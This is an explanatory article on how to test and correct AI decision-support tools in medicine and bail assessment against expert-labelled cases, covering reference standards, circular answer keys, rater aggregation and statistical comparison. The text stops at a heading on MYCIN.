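# Correcting AI recommendations with expert judgement and labelled cases

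## Decision support, labelled cases and the roles of the expert

A decision-support system is software that recommends a judgement or an action to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to suggest diagnoses and treatments, and courts use them to advise on bail, sentencing and parole. The people who build and buy the systems need experts to provide a standard for testing the recommendations and corrections that can improve the system. Both the standard and the corrections depend on cases with a known answer, and both become unreliable when one expert does too many jobs at once.

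*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The clinician can prescribe that drug or another one. Under the guidance, software counts as decision support when it informs the clinician's judgement without replacing it, and the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation instead of relying mainly on the output.

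The legal example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that some American courts use when a judge decides whether to release someone after an arrest. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, an initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists nine inputs covering the person's age, current charge and criminal record. Points for these inputs produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

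Judges in Utah need not follow the recommendation, according to Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. They often know things that the score leaves out. APPR gives as examples the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing, and the arguments of the prosecution and the defence.

In *Man and machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) separates three questions about how good such a tool is: how well it predicts, how its predictions compare with people's, and what judges do differently once they have it. A tool can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Dyevre concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

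### What a labelled case contains

A labelled case is a past or constructed case that records the information available when someone had to decide and the answer that counts as correct. A labelled bail case contains the nine PSA inputs and a record of what the person did after release. A labelled antibiotic case might contain the symptoms, the drug history and a laboratory result showing which drugs work against the infection.

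The stored answer is the reference answer. Much of the literature calls it "ground truth", which often makes it sound more certain than it is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from past candidates, each marked as good or not good. Those marks may be only someone's opinion. A verified answer is more reliable because it rests on evidence independent of both the system and the expert under test, such as a biopsy or a later outcome.

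An AI system's score can change greatly depending on where the correct answers come from. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial product found 92.3% of the diseased teeth when people reading the same X-rays supplied the correct answers, but 47.9% when those answers came from blinded readings of three-dimensional scans.

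Some cases never get a label because the outcome can be observed only after a particular decision. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. For example, someone held in jail cannot skip a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have done so if released. APPR reports that the PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million court records but could use only about half of them, because in the others the courts had detained the person or the data were incomplete.

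Developers divide their labelled cases into a training set and a test set. They adjust the system until its answers on the training cases come close to the labels, then test it on the cases they held out. With 1,000 cases, they might train on 800 and test on the remaining 200. They test on separate cases because a system can do well on familiar ones by memorising them. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases to build the tool and then tested it on another 500,000 from a different mix of jurisdictions, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

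It is easy to divide data wrongly between training and test sets without noticing. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Analysis for Pleural Effusion Detection on Thoracic Ultrasound*, a review of five studies of software that detects fluid around the lungs, found that most had split their data by image. Images of the same patient could therefore appear in both sets, and the software could score well by recognising the patient. Splitting the data by patient avoids this.

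### Measures of performance and agreement

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system or a person gets right. For example, 91 right answers in 100 cases is an accuracy of 91%. Accuracy does not show which kinds of mistake were made, so medical studies usually report two further figures.

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the system classifies correctly. If 100 patients have a disease and the system flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the system classifies correctly. If 900 patients are healthy and the system classifies 720 of them as healthy, its specificity is 80%.

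Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.90, the positive case has the higher score in 90% of such pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

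Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. It equals the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, all divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two doctors agree on 86% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kappa can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, which is convenient but a little risky, because two raters who make the same mistake raise their kappa.

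### Three jobs for an expert

Experts can supply the reference answers. They can also act as comparators, answering the cases without help so that the system's performance can be measured against theirs. And they can correct the system by changing its recommendations, with or without giving a reason. All three roles depend on expert judgement, which may be wrong, and a project team may be tempted to hire one person for all of them.

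Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, kept the first two jobs mostly apart. Their software grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale. They tested it on 1,958 photographs from 998 people, none of whom were in the development data. Three retina specialists set the reference answers by grading the photographs independently and then discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs for comparison. The software had a sensitivity of 97.0%, a specificity of 91.7% and an AUC of 0.986 for distinguishing mild or worse disease from none.

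The roles still overlap in one comparison. Krause and colleagues also scored each retina specialist's initial independent grades against the consensus that the specialist later helped to reach. The specialists scored between 0.82 and 0.91, and the ophthalmologists between 0.80 and 0.84, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The specialists may have scored higher because they are better graders or because each had a say in what counted as correct, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. The ophthalmologists are therefore the fairer comparison for the software, which scored 0.84.

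*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with 11 veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of dog and cat X-rays. The study had no biopsies or later outcomes to check the readings against. A finding counted as abnormal if at least half of the observers, including the program, had marked it abnormal. The radiologists and the program therefore helped set the standard used to assess them.

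Suppose that six radiologists split three against three on a finding. The program's vote then decides the majority, so the program is counted as right whether it marks the finding normal or abnormal. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a published critique of the study, rightly call this circular logic. It is harder to say how much it distorted the result. The program's vote changed nothing on the 47% of findings where all the observers agreed, and each radiologist had a vote too. The distortion comes from the close calls, which matter a good deal when the program's accuracy is 90.2% and the best radiologist's is 91.0%.

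The same study shows how accuracy can mislead. The consensus classed 84% of the findings as normal, so an observer who wrote "normal" every time would have been 84% accurate. The program was 90.2% accurate, but its sensitivity was 68.8%, meaning it missed nearly a third of the findings the consensus classed as abnormal.

Medical researchers named these problems well before the current software existed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses "incorporation bias" for cases where the reference answer includes the test under study, which makes the test look better than it is. "Diagnostic review bias" arises when the people who set the reference answer already know the test result. A positive result may lead them to search harder for disease.

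Correcting a system causes a related difficulty, because an expert who has seen the recommendation is no longer an unaided comparator. The Dane County trial gives an idea of the size of the effect. When the judge had not received the PSA recommendation, the decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. When the judge had received it, the figure was about 25%. The tool had shifted some of the decisions, so the decisions from the second group can't show how the judge would have done alone. (Ben-Michael and colleagues could make the comparison because chance determined which hearings came with a recommendation.)

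An even bigger problem arises when the same expert corrects the system and supplies the reference answers. Suppose a radiologist changes 200 of a program's recommendations, the developers retrain the program on those changes, and the same radiologist then marks the retest. A higher score shows that the program agrees with her more often. The program may also have become more accurate, but the retest can't establish that, because any error it learned from her counts as a correct answer.

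Specialists are scarce, which is an understandable reason to give the same expert more than one job. Ndiaye and colleagues note that the American and European boards for veterinary radiology have fewer than 2,000 members between them. A small team can still separate the jobs by settling the reference answers before anyone sees the system's output.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A system and an unaided expert each answer 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and every case has a verified answer.

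| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 820 | 90 | 910 |
| System wrong | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The system is right on 910 cases (91% accuracy) and the expert on 870 (87%). The table doesn't show how many of the correct answers are "yes", so we can't calculate sensitivity or specificity from it.

If the expert's own answers replace the verified answers as the reference, the expert's accuracy becomes 100% by definition, and the system's accuracy becomes the share of cases on which the two agree. They agree on 860 of the 1,000 cases, made up of the 820 that both got right and the 40 that both got wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no case are always the same. The expert now appears to be far ahead, though neither has changed any answers. The system's accuracy falls from 91% to 86% because the 90 cases that only it got right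 now count as errors, while the 40 that both got wrong count as successes.

### From reference answer to retested system

Checking and improving a system with expert help takes a series of steps, and the order matters:

1. Establish a reference answer for each case, verified where possible, and keep the system's output away from whoever sets it.
2. Divide the cases into training and held-out sets, with all the material on any one person in the same set.
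3. Have the system and unaided experts answer the same held-out cases, and score both against the reference answers.
4. Collect expert corrections on other cases and decide which of them to learn from. A correction is a claim that the system was wrong, and the claim needs checking too.
5. Update the system with the corrections that survive.
6. Retest it on held-out cases that played no part in the original training, the corrections or the update, and look for new errors as well as repaired ones.

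A good retest on the developer's own data is still an early result. Health Education England, which was responsible for training National Health Service staff, describes further stages: testing on data from another source, testing on local data where necessary, studies in working clinics, and monitoring for as long as the system is in use. It warns that many models do significantly worse on data from elsewhere.

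## How the correct answer to a case is established

Reference answers come from four main sources: a definitive test or later outcome, an independent panel that settles its disagreements, a majority vote, or a single expert. These are listed from most to least reliable, and mostly from most to least expensive.

Medical software developers often use the less demanding methods of establishing the correct answer. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 approved products that analyse images of the eye and found 167 datasets that researchers had used to measure diagnostic accuracy. One grader labelled 17% of the datasets, two graders labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%. The studies didn't give the number of graders for the remaining 32%. Graders usually worked from the same image as the software, and only a few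 datasets used additional information, such as a clinical examination. Most studies stated the graders' profession, but many described their experience only by calling them "trained" or "experts".

### Definitive tests and later outcomes

The definitive test for suspected mouth cancer is a biopsy, a laboratory examination of a tissue sample, but screening programmes normally reserve it for lesions that look suspicious to a specialist. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sorts mouth lesions into green, yellow and red from photographs taken on handheld devices. They screened 602 people in eastern Taiwan and judged that biopsying all of them would be neither feasible nor ethical.

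This selection can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 20 people in a screening programme have cancer, and doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, which confirms 15 of the 20 cancers. The system flagged 14 of those 15, but only 1 of the 5 that the doctors did not biopsy. Its true sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. On the biopsied cases alone it is 14 out of 15, or 93%, because that figure leaves out the 5 less obvious cancers.

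A biopsy can also mislead when a patient has several lesions, since a sample from one spot may not reflect the overall risk.

Later outcomes are slow to collect. In a talk at a medical imaging conference, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, said that acquiring the data for one study of heart tracings took several years because of regulation and the difficulty of extracting records (Allegretto, 2023, *SIIM*). Treatment can also change the outcome, so a successfully treated patient may look in the records like one who was never at risk.

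Researchers can avoid waiting for the correct answer by building cases whose answer they already know. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* (Baltrak and Deliaga, 2026) reviews software that measures curvature of the penis in boys with a congenital malformation. Surgeons often change their plan when the curve exceeds about 30 degrees. Early studies tested the software on 3D-printed models with known angles. The reference answers were exact, but the models had no blood, swelling or instrument shadows, so the results may overstate how well the software would perform in an operating theatre.

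### Panels with adjudication

When no definitive test is available, adjudication by a panel of experts is usually the next best option. Krause and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers usually accepted adjudication to full consensus as the best method, although few had compared it closely with the alternatives. In the datasets that Ong and colleagues reviewed, some groups discussed each disputed case, others passed it from grader to grader until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

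In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, one grader on site and another at a reading centre independently graded photographs of each eye's retina, and senior ophthalmologists resolved their disagreements. The graders did not know the algorithm's grades.

For measurements such as an angle, Baltrak and Deliaga propose that three blinded specialists measure each image independently and that the median be used as the reference answer. If the specialists measure 24, 28 and 41 degrees, the median is 28. The average is 31, which would put the patient on the other side of the 30-degree threshold because of one high reading. Baltrak and Deliaga would also flag this case for separate analysis, because the specialists differ by more than 10 degrees. That seems sensible, since a single number wouldn't show how uncertain the answer is.

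Panels take a lot of specialists' time. In the Taiwanese study, three specialists each reviewed 4,283 images, almost 13,000 readings in total, and then held a formal meeting to settle 112 disputed lesions. Dropping the disputed lesions would have been much easier, but the results would have been misleading. Among lesions on which the specialists had agreed from the start, 10 of the system's 22 red flags were correct (45%). With the disputed lesions included, 12 of 68 were correct (18%).

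Test sets can also lose hard cases before anyone grades them. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, individual readers called between 3% and 27% of retinal images ungradable. If a study removes ungradable images, the choice of reader therefore affects which cases the system is tested on. Liu and colleagues excluded 11% of their images for poor quality or failed acquisition, and acknowledge that this may have introduced selection bias.

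Even a careful panel can agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Its members may have learned the same mistaken rule, or the image may lack the information they need, and discussion doesn't help much in either case. This is one reason to prefer a reference answer based on different evidence, such as the three-dimensional scans that showed how much disease the dental software was missing.

### Majority votes and single experts

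A majority vote can settle the answer without a meeting. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a vote gives every rater the same weight, which can be a mistake when some are much better than others. If one specialist is right 95% of the time and two novices are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 82% of the time. The researchers would do better to use the specialist's answer alone.

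It isn't always obvious what counts as a vote. In the veterinary study, radiologists wrote ordinary reports, which Ndiaye and colleagues converted into "normal" or "abnormal" for each finding. If a radiologist didn't mention a finding that someone else had raised, the researchers counted that as a vote for normal. They counted a remark about an insignificant abnormality as a vote for abnormal. Joslyn and colleagues object that radiologists routinely leave out findings that don't matter clinically. A radiologist who followed usual practice could therefore appear to have missed something. The software didn't have this problem because it marked its findings explicitly.

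A single expert is the cheapest source, but that expert's personal habits become the standard of correctness. With only one set of answers, researchers can't measure disagreement. Baltrak and Deliaga make this point about the operating surgeon's estimate of curvature, which depends on the surgeon's experience and viewing angle. They would still record the estimate to show what current practice achieves, but would score it against the panel, as they would the software.

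### Estimating answers and error rates together

A vote would work better if accurate raters counted for more. The difficulty is that measuring a rater's accuracy seems to require the correct answers, which are what the vote was supposed to provide. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both from the raters' responses alone. For yes-or-no cases, a common version works as follows:

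1. Estimate the answer to each case, starting with a majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each rater's error rates. One rate covers saying "no" when the answer is "yes", and another covers the reverse.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

After the first vote, each answer is a probability. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, describes its two alternating steps. In one step, the program calculates the probability of "yes" by multiplying the overall share of "yes" cases by each rater's probability of responding as they did if "yes" were correct. It does the same for "no" and compares the two results.

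Here is an invented example. Rater A is right 95% of the time, and raters B and C are right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and half of the 1,000 cases are truly "yes". On average, they respond like this:

| Pattern of responses | Cases |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 350 |
| B and C disagree with A | 170 |
| A and C disagree with B | 240 |
| A and B disagree with C | 240 |

A agrees with the majority on 830 cases, and B and C on 760 each, so A starts with slightly more weight. When B and C both disagree with A, the first reweighting gives A a 33% chance of being right. The new answers then lower the estimated accuracy of B and C by more than they lower A's. At the fifth reweighting, A's chance passes 50%, and A's answer is chosen over the one B and C gave. A's chance settles at 89%, and the estimated accuracies settle at the true values of 95%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene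 call their algorithm "slow but sure", and in this example it takes hundreds of rounds to get close to these values.

The method works because, if raters do better than chance and make independent errors, the ones who agree most with the others are the most accurate. A agrees with B on 590 cases and with C on 590, but B and C agree on only 520, so under these assumptions A is the most accurate.

That reasoning fails when raters share their errors. Suppose that B and C learned at the same clinic and give identical answers to every case, 80% of them right. A is still right 95% of the time. B and C agree with each other on all 1,000 cases, and A agrees with them on 770. The method estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and that A is 77% accurate, which reverses their true ranking. Adding more cases of the same kind won't fix this.

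Statisticians call the missing condition conditional independence. Tests are conditionally dependent when their results remain correlated among people with the same true disease status (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*). *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two ways this can happen. The tests may measure the same biological signal, or they may all become less sensitive when the disease is mild. The second applies to human raters too, because three doctors who have never met will probably all miss the mildest cases.

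Researchers can add terms for shared errors to the model, but they may not have enough data to estimate them. Three raters answering "yes" or "no" can produce eight patterns of response, and because the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent. The basic model already has seven unknowns, which are the share of true "yes" cases and the sensitivity and specificity of each rater, so one more term would make eight, more than the data can determine. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem and proposes an algorithm that limits the number of unknowns. More recently, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data to test models that allow for shared errors between pairs of tests.

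Keddie and colleagues add that researchers often can't tell whether the dependence exists. Verifying a modest number of answers would help more here than refining the model. In the example above, B and C are supposed to be perfect, but 50 verified cases would reveal about 10 errors by them.

### How wrong reference answers change the scores

A set of reference answers is often called a key, as in an exam. Suppose a key for yes-or-no cases is wrong at rate *e*, and its errors are independent of the answers scored against it. Let *a* be the true accuracy of a system or person.

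An answer can match the key in two ways. Both can be right, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases. Or both can be wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

For two contestants with true accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the *e* at the front cancels and the observed gap is (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − 2*e*). If a system is 91% accurate, an expert is 87% accurate, and the key is wrong 10% of the time, the system scores 82.8% and the expert 79.6%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. The gap halves when the key is wrong 25% of the time and disappears when it is wrong half the time.

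By the same formula, a perfect system scores only 90% against a key that is wrong 10% of the time, so when a developer sees a score of 90%, the missing 10% may come from errors in the key. If the developer knows the key's error rate *e*, perhaps by checking a sample of the key against verified answers, the true accuracy is (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). For the system above, (0.828 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives 0.91 again.

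A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. When the system and the expert answer the same cases, researchers need about 1.6 times as many cases (1 divided by 0.8²) to detect the same difference if the answer key is wrong 10% of the time.

Independent errors of this kind at least affect both sides equally. On average, they narrow the measured gap without changing which side is ahead, as long as the answer key is right more than half the time.

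### Circular reference answers

An answer key distorts the comparison far more when its errors match those of either the expert or the system. In the previous section's 1,000 invented cases, using the expert's own answers as the key gave the expert 100% and the system 86%. That key is wrong on 13% of cases. Under the formula, a key with the same error rate, but with errors independent of theirs, would have given the system 80.3% and the expert 77.4%.

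Partly circular keys are more common and harder to spot. Ong and colleagues found that some studies with a single grader sent a case for adjudication only if the software and the grader disagreed. Similarly, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a 2019 study of a national screening programme, used the algorithm and regional grader's shared severity grade when they agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication.

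Suppose researchers apply this rule to the 1,000 cases, and a flawless adjudicator settles the 140 disagreements. The 40 cases that the system and the expert both got wrong now count as correct for both, which raises the system's accuracy from 91% to 95% and the expert's from 87% to 91%. The gap is still 4 points, and the adjudicator has reviewed 140 cases instead of 1,000, so the shortcut is defensible if the only question is which of the two is better. But it is a poor way to find out how safe they are, because it hides the errors that a doctor working with the system would be least likely to catch.

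In the veterinary study, on average only about five and a half of the 11 radiologists read each set of X-rays, so the software's vote carried more weight than the total suggests. Ndiaye and colleagues measured ambiguity by how much the observers disagreed, so the votes also determined which findings counted as difficult. Joslyn and colleagues point out that the software could make a straightforward finding look ambiguous by misreading it. Scoring each observer, whether radiologist or software, against the votes of the others would have avoided much of this.

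In the Taiwanese study the system had no vote, but the specialists could see whether it had marked each lesion green, yellow or red. Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement to match how the screening service worked, and they warn that it may have inflated the agreement between the specialists and the system. The specialists didn't accept every marking, however. They rejected 56 of the 68 red markings and found 4 high-risk lesions that the system had not marked red.

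It is harder to know what the specialists overlooked. The system caught 12 of the 16 lesions they considered high-risk, a sensitivity of 75%. If a reassuring label had led them to miss two other high-risk lesions, the true sensitivity would be 12 out of 18, or 67%. Even without such misses, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 90%.

The specialists' agreement with each other is not much reassurance either, because all three had seen the same colour beside each lesion. They gave the same answer 97.5% of the time before discussing any cases, with a kappa of 0.92, but some of that agreement may be shared error that came from the system. Measuring how much came from the system would require a second group of specialists to grade the images without seeing its output.

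### When the label comes from patients

Experts can take all these precautions and still measure the wrong thing. A 2021 study of knee pain, co-led by Obermeyer, shows how using a different label can reveal this mistake.

Doctors had long known that Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. One explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain. Another was that the standard X-ray grading scale, developed decades earlier in white British populations, missed something in the knee itself.

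Obermeyer and his co-authors trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training. Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Accounting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while accounting for the network's predictions instead reduced it to 6.1. Allegretto reports that the grades explained 9% of the racial gap and the network's predictions explained 43%.

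The network received only the X-ray, so if its predictions explain the pain, the image must contain signs of the cause. The researchers checked that it was not simply recognising a patient's race and predicting pain from that. Its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, and better than the radiologists' grades did.

If the researchers had used the radiologists' grades as the answer key, the network would have been marked wrong whenever it detected a source of pain that the grading scale missed. A larger panel wouldn't have helped, because all its members would have applied the same scale.

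Developers use expert labels partly because they are easy to get. According to US National Academies slides about the study, every hospital has X-rays stored with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find. The results also depend on which patients are in the training data. When the researchers retrained the network without Black patients, it explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

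A pain score is also an imperfect reference answer, because it depends on what a patient feels and chooses to report. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used.

Still, the choice of label could affect who gets treatment. The researchers estimated that if doctors used the network's severity score instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they had no record of how surgeons decided and could not test whether the additional patients would benefit.

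## Comparing the system and experts on the same cases

Once the reference answers exist, a fair comparison between the system and unaided experts has five requirements:

1. Both sides get the same held-out cases and the same information about each one.
2. The experts answer without seeing the system's output or each other's answers.
3. The researchers fix the scoring rule before anyone answers.
4. Several experts take part, and they resemble the people who would otherwise make the decision.
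5. The mix of cases resembles the mix that the system will meet in use.

The scoring rule can greatly change a system's measured accuracy. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 difficult published cases to o1-preview, a language model from OpenAI, which answered each with a list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. If a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis also counts, the figure is 97.9%. Researchers could report any of these as the model's accuracy, so they need to choose the scoring rule before they see the results.

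Giving the system and the experts the same information can mean excluding some cases. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compared an AI system called CaBot with doctors who had discussed difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers excluded cases in which the doctor already knew the diagnosis, had helped to treat the patient, or used test results missing from the case description. They also chose the most recent cases because the model might have memorised older ones during training.

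### Choosing the experts

Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, tested a system called Hip-Agent on 74 hospital cases. Fifteen physicians assessed the same cases. A separate panel of three senior surgeons had already settled the diagnoses, using follow-up records and, where available, findings from surgery.

Hip-Agent was right in 85.1% of the cases, hip consultants in 94.6%, and residents and fellows, who were still in training, in 73.5%. The average for all 15 physicians works out at about 80.5%, so the system did better than the average physician but worse than the consultants. The comparison that matters is with whoever would see the patient if the hospital didn't have the system.

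How the experts get their cases also affects the comparison. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), every language model answered all 60 cases, while each physician answered six and could favour those in their own subspecialty. This choice probably raised the physicians' scores. The design is reasonable if patients usually reach the right specialist, but it is a poor way to estimate how an ordinary clinic would do.

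### Choosing the cases and the information

Researchers often add extra positive cases when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, a test set of 1,000 contains only about 10 of them, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. The trouble starts when someone quotes the overall accuracy on the enriched set, because

accuracy = (share of positives × sensitivity) + (share of negatives × specificity).

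Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, while an expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the system is right 81.5% of the time and the expert 93.5%. On a test set where 60% have the disease, the system is right 89% of the time and the expert 86%. The ranking reverses even though each one's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, then using them to calculate accuracy for the clinic's actual share of patients with the disease.

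*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares four language models with a group of physicians on 40 cases based on a Chinese catalogue of rare diseases. This case mix is extreme because no patient has a common condition such as ordinary back pain. The test therefore doesn't penalise a model for suggesting rare diseases too readily.

Case difficulty has a similar effect. Hip-Agent was right in 94.4% of easy cases, 92.0% of moderate ones and 46.2% of complex ones. Long and colleagues chose the mix of 36 easy, 25 moderate and 13 complex cases, so the overall accuracy of 85.1% partly reflects that choice. The same system would score about 78% with equal numbers of each, and above 90% in a clinic where only 5% of cases were complex.

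Withholding patients' histories from the expert can change the result even when the cases stay the same. Suppose a system that reads only X-rays is right on 910 of 1,000 cases, and a radiologist who normally reads the patients' notes too is right on 870. Suppose also that the answer depends on the notes in 200 of the cases. She gets 180 of those right with the notes but only 100 without them, so withholding them lowers her total to 790 and widens the system's lead from four percentage points to twelve. The researchers could still say that the system and the radiologist saw the same material.

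When the system can use only part of the information an expert normally has, researchers should compare it with experts given the same part and also with experts given everything. The first comparison shows whether the system or the expert interprets the image better, and the second shows whether the system would improve on current practice.

### What disagreements reveal

In the invented table of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the system and the expert are both right on 820. They disagree on 140, and the system is right on 90 of these (64%). Always following the expert therefore gives 870 right answers (87%), and always following the system gives 910 (91%). Someone who could always tell which of the two was right when they disagreed would reach 960 (96%).

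The 96% is an upper limit, reached only by picking the right side in every disagreement. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give about 890 right answers, fewer than following the system every time. To do better than the system, a person has to pick the right side in more than 64% of the disagreements. Someone who did so in 80% of them would get 932 right answers. Finding out whether doctors or judges come close to that with a real system would take a different kind of study.

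The remaining 40 cases, which both got wrong, are a bigger worry, because a hospital that reviews only the disagreements will never find them.

Forty shared errors is also more than chance would produce. If the system and the experts erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 13% × 9% of the cases, or roughly 12 in 1,000. Finding shared errors requires checking some of the agreed cases against verified answers. A random sample of 100 from the 860 agreements would turn up about five.

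### Testing whether the difference is real

The system got 40 more cases right than the expert. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how easily chance could produce a difference this large. It uses only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest add the same amount to each score.

If the two were equally accurate, each would be right in about half of the 140 disagreements, or 70. Call the number that only the system got right *b* and the number that only the expert got right *c*. The test statistic is

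(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 50)² / 140 = 1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4.

If the system and the experts were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the system's lead. The 95% confidence interval for that lead, about 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points, is more useful because a lead of 1.7 points might not justify the cost of the system.

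Testing the system and the expert on the same cases helps here. If each had answered a different set of 1,000 cases and scored the same 91% and 87%, the equivalent statistic would be about 8.2, and some of the difference could have come from one side getting easier cases.

Small studies provide much less evidence. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the system would be right in 9 disagreements and the expert in 5, and the statistic would be only 16/14, or about 1.1. Brodeur and colleagues used the test to compare two models on the same 70 cases. The newer model, o1-preview, gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 72.9%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015).

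McNemar's test compares the system with one expert. When several experts judge the same cases, their answers to each case may be related, so pooling them as separate observations can overstate the precision of the results. The five consultants in the hip study gave 370 answers about only 74 patients. Their published confidence interval, 92.3% to 96.9%, is what the usual formula gives for 370 unrelated answers. It is probably too narrow, because one misleading scan can lead several consultants to make errors. Researchers can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole cases, keeping all the answers to each case together.

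### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as one error each. Few patients would. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 invented cases are truly positive and the errors divide like this:

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Expert | 20 | 110 | 130 |

The system still has the higher accuracy. But if a missed case does as much harm as *k* false alarms, the system's errors do as much harm as 50*k* + 40 false alarms, and the expert's as much as 20*k* + 110. These are equal when 30*k* = 70, so the expert is preferable if a missed case is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the system's errors do as much harm as 540 false alarms, and the expert's as much as 310.

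The system may still be worth using. If it produces a score, the developers can lower the threshold, and it may then beat the expert on total harm from errors as well. They should choose the new threshold using other cases and test it on fresh ones. Statistics can't determine the value of *k*, because it is a judgement about harm, and people who already know the results will be tempted to pick the value that favours their side.

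### MYCIN and comparison by expert rating

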